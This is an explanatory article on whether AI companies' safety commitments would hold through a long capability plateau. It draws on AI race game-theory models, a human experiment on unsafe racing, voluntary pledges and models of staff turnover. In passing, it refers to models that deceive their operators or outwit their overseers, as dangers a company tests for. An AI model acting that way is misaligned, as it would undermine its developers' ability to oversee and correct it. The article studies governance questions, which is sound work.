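# Alignment commitments in AI projects during long capability plateaus

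## What a capability plateau would test

Alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their developers and users intend. Several of the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, gave safety as a main reason for their creation. A company or laboratory created for that reason is a safety-founded organisation. These organisations made their alignment promises while AI was improving quickly, and most of the worry about whether the promises will hold is that a company in a hurry cuts corners. Less attention goes to the possibility that AI progress will stall for years. The promises would then have to hold after the excitement had faded, some of the money had gone and many of the people who made them had left.

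No large organisation founded to focus on safety has experienced such a stall, and in December 2026 progress is accelerating. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from mathematical models of races, studies of staff turnover, earlier slumps in AI, small projects whose own research stalled, the conduct of today's AI companies, other dangerous industries, and the legal forms owners have used to protect an organisation's purpose.

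### What counts as a plateau

A capability plateau is a period of several years in which the best AI systems improve little. A short lull would not test a company's safety promises. If a year passes between two notable models, the people who wrote the promises still work there, the budget they negotiated is still in place, and everyone expects the next model to be better. After five years with little improvement, few of these things are still true. The promises would then depend on institutional constancy, which means that an organisation faithfully keeps its commitments over many generations of staff.

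"Gain little" is harder to define. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a claim such as AI "hitting the wall" needs a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. No such scale exists for AI. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, measure something related to ability, but equal gains in score can reflect unequal gains in ability. Flat scores might mean that the systems have stopped improving, or only that the test has run out of hard questions. So no single chart will show when a plateau has begun, and companies and their critics will probably argue about whether one has.

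A workable rule for identifying a plateau would use several measures. One candidate is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that slowed to one or two points a year for three years, and other measures were just as flat, it would clearly be a plateau.

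An AI winter, unlike a capability plateau, is a period of sharply reduced funding for and interest in AI. (One forecaster sets the threshold at a fall of at least half in yearly worldwide investment.) Either can happen without the other, though people tend to merge the two ideas because past winters followed years of disappointing results. Investors can withdraw while research continues. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all acknowledged an AI bubble while remaining optimistic about the technology. Investors can also continue to fund a field after disappointing results. Companies failed to deliver self-driving cars on time and public interest fell, yet investors put more than $12 billion into the field in 2021.

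A company whose models have stopped improving is on a plateau only if its rivals' models have stopped improving too. If its rivals are still moving, the company has fallen behind, and the pressure on its safety rules comes from trying to catch up.

Finally, revenue can stall while capability grows, for instance because competitors cut their prices. A company has the weakest excuse for trimming safety work then, because the danger is growing.

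### The pace in late 2026 and the case for a slowdown

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, up from the previous record of 169, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

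People disagree about how far such numbers apply to ordinary work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI records in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard for an employee. None of these findings amounts to a plateau, though. Even Naam describes internal horizons that grew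 between June and October, but far more slowly than the forecasts.

A plateau, if one comes, may affect some abilities more than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) therefore works well. Judgement is harder to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A company might one day argue, with some reason, that its systems had levelled off in strategy and judgement while its coding products kept improving. Whether the company should then relax its safety rules would depend on which abilities the rules were meant to guard against.

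The strongest evidence against an early plateau is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic with unusual access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

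Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. A system's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the gains from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to methods, or between four and nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so the boost from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same arithmetic also implies that progress would slow if the boost stopped growing, even with no shortage of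 power or chips.

Most forecasts of a slowdown rest on those shortages. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024, estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would be feasible by 2030, a step up as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Beyond that, electric power would probably run short first, then chip manufacturing capacity. Some forecasters also expect money to run short. The largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million. The cost rose about 300-fold over the next five years, and another such rise would bring a single run in 2030 to somewhere near $500 billion. On this view, nobody could afford that unless AI had transformed the economy by then, so progress would taper off.

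Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes the milder position that growth can continue to 2030, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why it might not. Growth in one input has already slowed, but capability growth sped up anyway. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The date of a plateau may also be hard to predict. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, expected tenfold yearly growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, and in November 2026 the rate was still about tenfold.

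### The four parts of a commitment

An alignment commitment is a developer's promise, backed by resources, to make its AI systems act as intended and to hold back development or release when it cannot show that they do. Its four parts are the wording, the budget, the staff who do the work, and their authority to stop development or release. Outsiders mostly see the wording, which a company publishes in a safety framework that explains which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

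Larkfield, an invented company, has a rule that no model goes on sale until tests show that it does not deceive its operators. Its safety team has 60 researchers and a fifth of the company's computing power, and the team's head can block a release.

Larkfield could weaken its rule by changing "no model goes on sale until" to "we aim not to sell a model before." The change would have no visible effect until the head of safety tried to block a product and the chief executive pointed to the new wording. Or the rule could stay the same while the safety team's share of computing power fell from a fifth to a twentieth. The team would still run its tests, but they would be shorter, so they would find fewer problems and more models would pass.

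The staff can change while the headcount stays the same. Suppose the 30 researchers who cared most about deception leave over three years and Larkfield replaces them with engineers from the product side. This is selective exit, in which the people who care most about the founding purpose leave at a higher rate than others, and it would not show up in the budget. Authority is probably the easiest part to lose quietly. A single change to the organisation chart could make the head of safety report to the head of sales and reduce a veto to advice.

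Erosion is weakening of this sort in any of the four parts, without new evidence that the danger is smaller. Mission drift is a broader process in which an organisation gradually moves away from its founding purpose. Larkfield might follow its rule for every chatbot it sells and still become, contract by contract, a maker of targeting software, which nobody had in mind when they wrote the rule.

### Erosion or justified revision

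A cut to a safety budget can be a justified revision of a commitment rather than a breach. A revision is justified if it follows from new evidence about the danger or about what works, and a plateau may be such evidence. Suppose a company set its budget in the belief that systems able to outwit their overseers were three years away. If six years pass and such systems look no nearer, the company has no good reason to keep spending as if they were imminent. But a plateau that might justify a cut also tempts the company to make one, and the internal memo would read the same whether or not the cut was justified.

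Which safety work a company can cut during a plateau depends on which danger has receded. The company has fewer markedly stronger models to examine, so it can reasonably shrink the team that examines them. The systems already in use are no safer, and more people use them every year, so the plateau gives no reason to monitor them less. The case for cutting long-term research is arguable. Delay does less harm when the danger is further off, but slow research also has time to produce results, which it may not have when capabilities advance quickly. A plateau can also end abruptly, and a company that has dissolved a research team may need years to rebuild it.

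The most practical test is whether the organisation named the reason for the change in advance. Larkfield might write that if the best systems improve by less than a set amount over three years, it will halve its testing of new models, and that it will restore the testing within six months if progress resumes. This commits the company before it knows which policy will benefit it. A reason first given in the same quarter as a revenue shortfall deserves much less trust.

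Anthropic has a rule of this form for the opposite case, dramatic acceleration. Cotra reports that the company's framework, in the version effective from July 2026, sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic meets the threshold if progress reaches that rate, or the company expects it to, and the cause is plausibly AI's contribution to the research rather than extra computing power or other inputs. Although the rule is about as explicit as such rules get, people still disagree about whether its conditions hold. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks, based on METR's findings, that the company has already crossed it. A threshold for slow progress would lead to the same disagreement, and Lewis's missing scale would make it worse.

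Advance notice does not guarantee that a change is justified, because a company can write its triggers so loosely that any bad year meets them. A company also can't foresee every good reason for a change. If a better method makes an old test worthless, the company should drop the test even if nobody predicted this. A change without advance notice may therefore still be a justified revision, but the company has to show its evidence and limit any cuts to the work that the evidence concerns. A firm that cites slow progress when it shrinks its safety team, but tells investors the same month that a breakthrough is near, shows that slow progress is not its real reason.

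### Would a plateau harm commitments or help them?

People who have thought about a slump in AI disagree about this. Most of them write about a crash in share prices rather than a plateau, so some of their arguments apply only if a plateau leads to a crash.

The pessimistic case begins with lost revenue. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a turn from civilian chatbots to autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis as a possible "economic survival strategy" for AI firms after a crash, and notes that the Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. That would be mission drift under financial pressure. A company that made this turn would have new customers to please and would find it hard to refuse them, though it would not necessarily weaken its release rules.

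Urgency would fade too. Safety teams ask their colleagues to accept delays because they expect danger soon, and that argument loses its force by the fifth year of a plateau. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht sees the same problem in public debate. He expects the core investments in AI progress to survive a slump, but he worries about the policy experts, most of whom earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would move faster than people expected. If it then moves slower, both their reputations and their proposals suffer. Of the pessimistic arguments, this one applies best to a plateau because it depends on disappointment rather than a crash.

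Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, pays for a good deal of safety work outside the companies. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a post on one of the movement's forums, warns that donors whose wealth is in AI shares could lose it just when donations are most needed, because advanced AI is going badly. The post considers the reply that AI shares are more likely to fall because AI has disappointed, and rejects it on technical grounds. But in a plateau AI would have disappointed, so donations would shrink, and perhaps some of the need for them would too.

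Optimists argue that a plateau would ease the race between companies. If nobody expects a decisive lead soon, a company loses less by waiting, and researchers get years to work on problems that now arise faster than they can solve them. A slump might also make it easier to pass laws. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, another forum discussion, suggests using a lull in technology lobbying, together with popular discontent, to secure international treaties and controls on large models. One contributor favours approval before sale, which would require developers to design a model around specified uses and have independent auditors vet the safety tests.

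Even people who hold this prediction treat it as conditional. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a crash would catch safety advocates "flat-footed", partly because researchers and funders have worked so closely with the laboratories, and proposes paying for a separate movement outside the field. The opportunity for new laws depends on AI companies being poor and unpopular, but pessimists expect the same conditions to wreck the companies' own safety work. The advocates' donors may also have less money to give.

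If the pessimists are right, safety's share of staff and computing power should fall during a plateau. The share matters more than the size, since a company that halves everything has not singled safety out. The cuts should follow bad quarters. Companies with secure incomes should keep their commitments, and if they weaken them too, fading urgency is a better explanation than lack of money. Experienced safety researchers should leave faster than colleagues in other departments, and independent safety groups should lay people off when AI stock prices drop.

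If the optimists are right, companies should wait longer between finishing a model's training and releasing it, because no rival is about to overtake them. Safety's share of research should hold or grow. Legislatures should pass binding rules during the slump, and the rules should survive the recovery. Such laws would also be consistent with everything the pessimists expect, because companies' own commitments could weaken while the law grows stronger. Counting new statutes would therefore be a poor way to measure those commitments. A better test would come in the first year after progress resumes, when a head of safety who has not blocked anything for years has to stop a product that the whole company has been waiting for.

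## How the distance of the prize affects safety in AI race models

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) formalised the optimists' main claim in a game-theoretic model of developers racing for supremacy in some field of AI. They varied the distance to the finish and found that developers who skip safety work usually crowd out those who do it when the finish is near, but the safe developers usually prevail when it is far away. The model would therefore favour the optimists if a plateau only moved the finish further away, but a plateau would probably have other effects too, some of which push the model's results the other way.

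### The rules of the race

Two developers race through W development steps. At each step they share a benefit b, the revenue from their products so far, in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete the last step also wins a prize B, much larger than b, and they split it if they finish together. Following safety precautions costs a developer c per step and limits it to speed 1, while ignoring them costs nothing and allows a higher speed, s.

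Ignoring precautions carries two risks. A disaster may destroy everything the developer has earned, with probability p_r if the developer is unsafe at every step and half that if the developer is unsafe half the time. Others may also notice the unsafe work, which happens with probability p_fo at each step, and the developer then earns nothing from that step.

In the paper's main example, developers split a benefit (b) of 4 at each step, safety takes 1 (c) from a safe developer's share, unsafe developers move 1.5 times (s) as fast as safe ones, and the final prize (B) is 10,000. Ignoring detection, two safe developers each get 2 per step and keep 1 after spending 1 on safety. Two unsafe developers keep 2 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe developer gets 2.4 because it is faster. The safe one gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after spending 1 on safety.

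Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest are conditionally safe, meaning they begin safely and then copy what their rival did at the previous step. Developers meet in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns more rather than work out the best strategy, though they occasionally change strategy at random. Of any two strategies, the one that earns more against an even mixture of both is more likely to take over.

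### Short races and long races

The result depends on how the prize per step, B/W, compares with the revenue per step, b. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so revenue of 4 per step hardly matters. At 2,500 steps, the two are equal. In the million-step race that Han and colleagues use for the distant case, the prize is worth 0.01 per step, so revenue almost entirely determines the result.

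In a short race, two unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn 1.5 times as much per step unless a disaster takes it away. Two safe developers therefore do better only if the disaster probability is above 0.33 (in general, 1 − 1/s, where s is the relative speed of unsafe development). Safe conduct spreads by imitation only if that probability is above 0.78 (in general, 1 − 1/(3s)). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Across both kinds of rival, unsafe developers therefore win three times as much, 1.5 times as fast, which gives them a 4.5-fold advantage, ignoring disasters.

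The paper calls the range of disaster probabilities between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone. In this range, all the developers would earn more if they all developed safely, but imitation leads them all to develop unsafely. Above 0.78, fear of disaster keeps them safe without regulation, and below 0.33 they earn most by taking the risk. The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers in the race, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from everyone else.

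Conditionally safe developers have a better chance in a long race. Against an unsafe rival, they lose out only at the first step and match it afterwards, and with each other they earn the safe income throughout. In a short race, they retaliate too late, because the unsafe rival already has a lead that it will keep. If nobody detects unsafe work, the paper's formulas imply that conditionally safe developers beat unsafe ones in a very long race when the probability of disaster exceeds c/b, which is 0.25 in the example. Developers who are always safe need a probability above 0.64.

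The 2,500-step border is therefore only rough. With a disaster probability of 0.6 and a one-in-ten chance of detection at each step, conditionally safe developers have the advantage from about 2,900 steps under the formulas, but always-safe developers have it only from about 22,000. Retaliation can also disappear from a population, because the two kinds of safe developer behave identically and earn the same when nobody is unsafe. The population can then drift towards always-safe developers, which leaves it with no defence against the first unsafe newcomer.

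Han and colleagues also find that a long race can produce too much safety. In the example without detection, the developers as a group earn more by being safe only if the disaster probability exceeds 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, safety can prevail even though everyone would earn more by taking risks. They recommend that policy encourage risk-taking in that range.

This advice depends on the model's measure of welfare, which is the developers' average earnings. In the model, a developer hit by a disaster loses its earnings and nothing else, whereas the disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent would mostly hurt other people. The result also depends on who bears the risk. When a conditionally safe developer meets an unsafe one, its payoff formula includes no chance of disaster, even though it copies its rival's unsafe conduct for nearly the whole race. In a variant where a disaster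 hits every racer, the zone in which risk-taking needs encouragement shrinks and then disappears.

### Is a plateau a longer race?

The model compares races of different fixed lengths. It doesn't include a plateau, and nobody in it learns halfway through that the race has become longer. Treating a plateau as a rise in W is an interpretation, and a plateau might change the other quantities too.

Revenue matters most. Suppose customers lose interest during the plateau and revenue, b, falls from 4 to 2, while safety still costs 1. Two safe developers then make no profit, because each one's half of the revenue only covers its precautions. Conditionally safe developers now start to beat unsafe ones only when the probability of disaster reaches 0.5, up from 0.25. A longer race therefore helps safety only if revenue doesn't fall much. Revenue might last, since companies can keep selling a technology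 that has stopped improving.

A plateau might also make cutting corners less useful, because nobody can move much faster than anyone else. This would help safety in a long race, but in a short one it widens the dilemma zone, since even a tiny lead still wins the whole prize.

| Race | Developers as a group earn more by being safe if the disaster probability exceeds | Safe conduct beats unsafe conduct if it exceeds |
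|---|---|---|
| Short, unsafe speed 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Short, unsafe speed 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Very long, revenue 4 per step | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Very long, revenue 2 per step | 1.00 (never) | 0.50 |

The rows for very long races assume no detection and developers who retaliate.

Companies also act on how close they believe the finish is. If executives spend a ten-year plateau expecting a breakthrough next year, they behave as if the race were short. If they accept that the finish is distant, their safe conduct is a habit that happens to be advantageous. Once progress resumes and the finish appears close, unsafe developers again do better and others imitate them. An alignment commitment would have to hold at that point, and nothing in the model ensures that it would.

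The model also has no bankruptcy, no investors and no staff. A developer can earn less than its rival for a million steps and still be there at the end. Real companies have bills. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the rule about deceptive models, has running costs of 0.8 per step on top of its safety work. Against a safe rival it earns 1 and survives. Against an unsafe rival it earns 0.6 and slowly goes broke, while dropping its precautions would bring in 2. Larkfield would then cut safety to meet its payroll, with no thought of the prize. The revenue that makes safe conduct attractive in a long race would be its reason for abandoning it. (Researchers have measured what financial distress does to safety in other industries.)

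A slump that shrinks every AI firm's budget might make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, more dangerous or less. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it raises the danger on one side of a critical market size and lowers it on the other. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so a plateau that reduced the number of competitors could improve safety.

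### Racing without a finish line

Newer models help separate the effect of the prize from other reasons to hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

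Two forces besides ordinary impatience produce the difference. The companies compete for a commercial prize, and each ignores the danger to its rivals. When Gan removes the competition first, over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability closes. That share depends on which force is removed first, and averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65% of the gap. The average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

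That supports the optimists if a plateau makes companies forget about the prize. But the contest's large role comes partly from the model's assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research. Impatience and the ignored danger explain only a small part of that haste, so the model attributes the rest to the contest. If real companies hurry for some other reason, such as investors who want quarterly growth, the model would attribute that haste to the contest too.

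*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at top speed. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other.

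Faster safety progress favours restraint in this model. The closest equivalent to a plateau would be a fall in the top speed of capability progress to just above the speed of safety progress. That makes restraint easier, but Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can persist even when the two speeds are almost equal, because a firm that is slightly ahead still earns more every day, even without a final prize. The model leaves out a complete standstill in capability, during which safety research would overtake capability if it were still funded.

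Patience also encourages restraint, because a firm that values distant profits has more to lose from a disaster. A firm in financial trouble that may not exist in two years therefore has little reason to protect its profits in ten. Secrecy weakens restraint, because a firm that can hide its internal progress for a while before deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The conditionally safe developers in the earlier model are also vulnerable to secrecy, since they can copy only what they can see.

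A slower race is not automatically safer, because the benefit of a plateau depends heavily on safety research, which the plateau gives companies an excuse to cut. Gan divides the danger into a part from training stronger models and a part from using existing ones. A plateau would remove most of the first. The second accumulates every month and shrinks only as safety knowledge grows. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research at the normal level reduces the danger at a given capability to 36% of what it was. Half of that learning happens without dedicated computing power, so a company that stopped its dedicated safety research at the start of a plateau would still see the danger fall, but only to about 60% of its starting level after the first year.

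### An experiment with paid volunteers

The developers in these models follow rules that the modellers chose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let people choose instead. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338.

Each participant played as a company against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps, and they earned the same amounts per round as in the example above (1, 0.6, 2.4 or 2). From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had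 earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, even though a winner in the 90% group who had always played Unsafe had only a one in ten chance of keeping the money. Before collecting any data, the researchers had registered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90%. Participants' taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how they played.

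The researchers then added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups. This suggests that risk does matter when the difference is large. The result is weaker evidence than a successful registered prediction, because the researchers designed this group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

They also searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen it, depending on the statistical model. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later. Even the copying effect is less certain than it looks, because it just misses the usual threshold for significance in the preregistered regression (p = 0.057).

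The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis accounts for first-round choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) if it doesn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment has not established that falling behind drives unsafe development, but that is a reasonable hypothesis to test next.

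The main limitation for plateaus is that Fernández Domingos and Han never varied the length of the race. The prize was worth about 11 units per round and the revenue at stake was 4, so everyone played a fairly short race. An experiment on plateaus would keep the prize at 100 and run for 100 rounds, or would announce midway that the end had moved further away. If copying carries over to companies, their behavior when progress stalls will matter, because companies that are already cutting corners would give each other reasons to continue. Some companies already make their safety pledges depend on what rivals do.

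### Pledges with penalties

If developers copy each other, an agreement might start them off safely. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such an agreement to the race model. Before the race begins, two developers can pledge to be safe throughout, and the pledge takes effect only if both sign. If one signs and then acts unsafely, either its partner slows it down, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution does. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty for being unsafe.

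This produces five strategies. Some developers sign, keep their pledge and punish cheats. Some sign and keep their pledge but leave the punishing to others. Some sign and cheat. The rest refuse to sign, and either act unsafely or act safely without a pledge. Developers who keep their pledges act unsafely when a rival refuses to sign, so refusing has a downside even though nobody punishes it.

When the disaster probability is low, the open refusers who take risks prevail, which is also where developers gain most from speed. In the lower part of the dilemma zone the punishers prevail, and at higher probabilities developers act safely without a pledge. The arrangement works less well when punishing cheats slows the punishers too much, and if they lose as much speed as the cheats, some cheats survive. Institutional penalties give similar results without slowing the punishers, though smaller penalties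 again protect safety less well in the dilemma zone.

In this model, penalties that apply to every developer also suppress risk-taking that benefits the developers. Letting developers refuse a safety pledge avoids this problem. But the model again counts only the developers' earnings. An AI company's openness about refusing every safety pledge does not protect the people its systems might harm.

Han and colleagues ran the model only for races of 100 steps, so they did not test whether pledges would last through a long one. The payoff formula suggests that a penalty slowing a cheat from speed 1.5 to 0.5 would reduce its revenue against a safe partner from 2.4 to about 1.3 per step. The penalty would still hurt a cheat in a long race, provided that customers kept paying for speed and somebody kept checking for broken pledges.

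Real pledges often carry no penalty for breaking them. On September 29, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no speed limit, and predicts that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone also achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. During a plateau, the missing speed limit would matter less and the audits more, because most of the danger would come from systems already in use. The lack of penalties would also matter more, because a company short of money could let its audits lapse without being punished.

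## Staff turnover and the survival of founding values

The race models treat a developer as a single player who never changes. A real company replaces its people, and a plateau gives it time to replace most of them. If 15% of the staff leave each year, only 20% of the founding group remains after ten years. This turnover could dilute the founders' values, but staff can also pass values on to their successors. In the best-known formal model of how they do so, growth weakens a culture more than decline does.

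### How newcomers take on a culture

*Keeping the Faith* (1991), by the organisation theorists J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, presents a simulated organisation in which each member has a score for how fully they have absorbed the culture that management wants. Recruits arrive with varying scores, and a more selective employer gets recruits with higher ones. Socialisation then changes each recruit's score, as managers pull it towards the approved culture and colleagues pull it towards their own level. Scores also decay as some of what people have learned fades. Members who fit in badly are more likely to leave. The simulation varies the strength of these forces, the rates at which people join and leave, and the rate at which the organisation grows or shrinks.

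Harrison and Carroll found that the average score settles at a stable level even when turnover is high, and that culture is stronger in shrinking organisations than in growing ones. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why. Scores run from 0 to 1, and new hires arrive at 0.5. Each year, teaching closes 30% of the gap between a person's score and 1, while forgetting removes 5% of the score. Hiring lowers the average by r(m − 0.5), where m is the current average and r is the year's hires as a share of the staff. The average stops changing when the gain from teaching equals the losses from forgetting and hiring, at m = (0.3 + 0.5r) / (0.35 + r).

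| Situation (illustrative) | Yearly hires as a share of staff | Long-run average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | 60% | 0.63 |
| Constant size, high turnover | 30% | 0.69 |
| Constant size, low turnover | 10% | 0.78 |
| Hiring freeze | 0% | 0.86 |
| Hiring freeze, teaching cut by two thirds | 0% | 0.67 |

High turnover leaves the culture weaker but stable, because each new group of recruits gets the same teaching as the last. In this simple version, where the people who leave are typical of the staff, exits matter only because the company hires replacements, since without new hires everyone left to be taught is a veteran.

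Anthropic has been hiring at about the rate in the first row of the table, and OpenAI somewhat more slowly. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks the careers of researchers and engineers. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic's rate, at least 60% of these staff at the end of any year would have joined that year, and at OpenAI's rate about half. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had been there for three and a half years when he resigned in the autumn of 2026. That made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", he wrote in an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

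If growth dilutes a company's founding values, this has been happening at AI companies throughout the boom. A plateau that slowed hiring would give them time to teach those values to the staff they already have.

The table's last row shows the main danger, which is that cutting the teaching by two thirds cancels nearly all the benefit of the freeze. Teaching takes up senior people's time, which a company short of money may want for sales. Fortune reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he spends a third to 40% of his time on the company's culture. The US nuclear navy has trained successive generations of officers to the same standards for decades, which suggests that teaching can outlast the founders if the organisation keeps funding it.

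The score also measures agreement with whatever culture management wants. If Larkfield's managers spent a plateau teaching everyone that the company must win contracts to survive, its culture might grow stronger every year while the commitment to test for deception faded. The model therefore supports only the claim that decline helps managers pass on their own values, which may no longer be the founders'.

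Harrison and Carroll's later book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021), extended the model to top management teams, failing organisations and mergers. Mergers might become common among stalled AI companies trying to save money. Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* describes a related simulation in which every member influences every other, with more influence between people who are more culturally alike. If people listen most to colleagues who resemble them, a safety team could keep its values and still lose influence over the product teams.

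### When committed staff leave first

In the 1991 model, people who fit in badly are the most likely to leave, so departures strengthen the culture. Selective exit weakens it, because the people most likely to leave are those who fit best. The arithmetic below is an illustration using assumed exit rates, because nobody has published the actual ones.

Suppose a company keeps a constant size and replaces everyone who leaves. Committed staff leave at a yearly rate d_c and everyone else at a rate d_u, and a share h of new hires is committed. Nobody changes their mind. If C is the committed share of the staff, the company loses C·d_c committed people a year and gains h times all the departures, which is h·(C·d_c + (1 − C)·d_u). The share stops changing when the two are equal:

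C = h·d_u / ((1 − h)·d_c + h·d_u)

If half of new hires are committed and everyone leaves at the same rate, half of the staff will eventually be committed, whatever that rate is. If committed staff leave at 20% a year and the others at 10%, the committed share settles at one third. If the rates are reversed, it settles at two thirds. To keep the share at one half while committed staff leave twice as fast, the company would have to fill two thirds of its vacancies with committed people.

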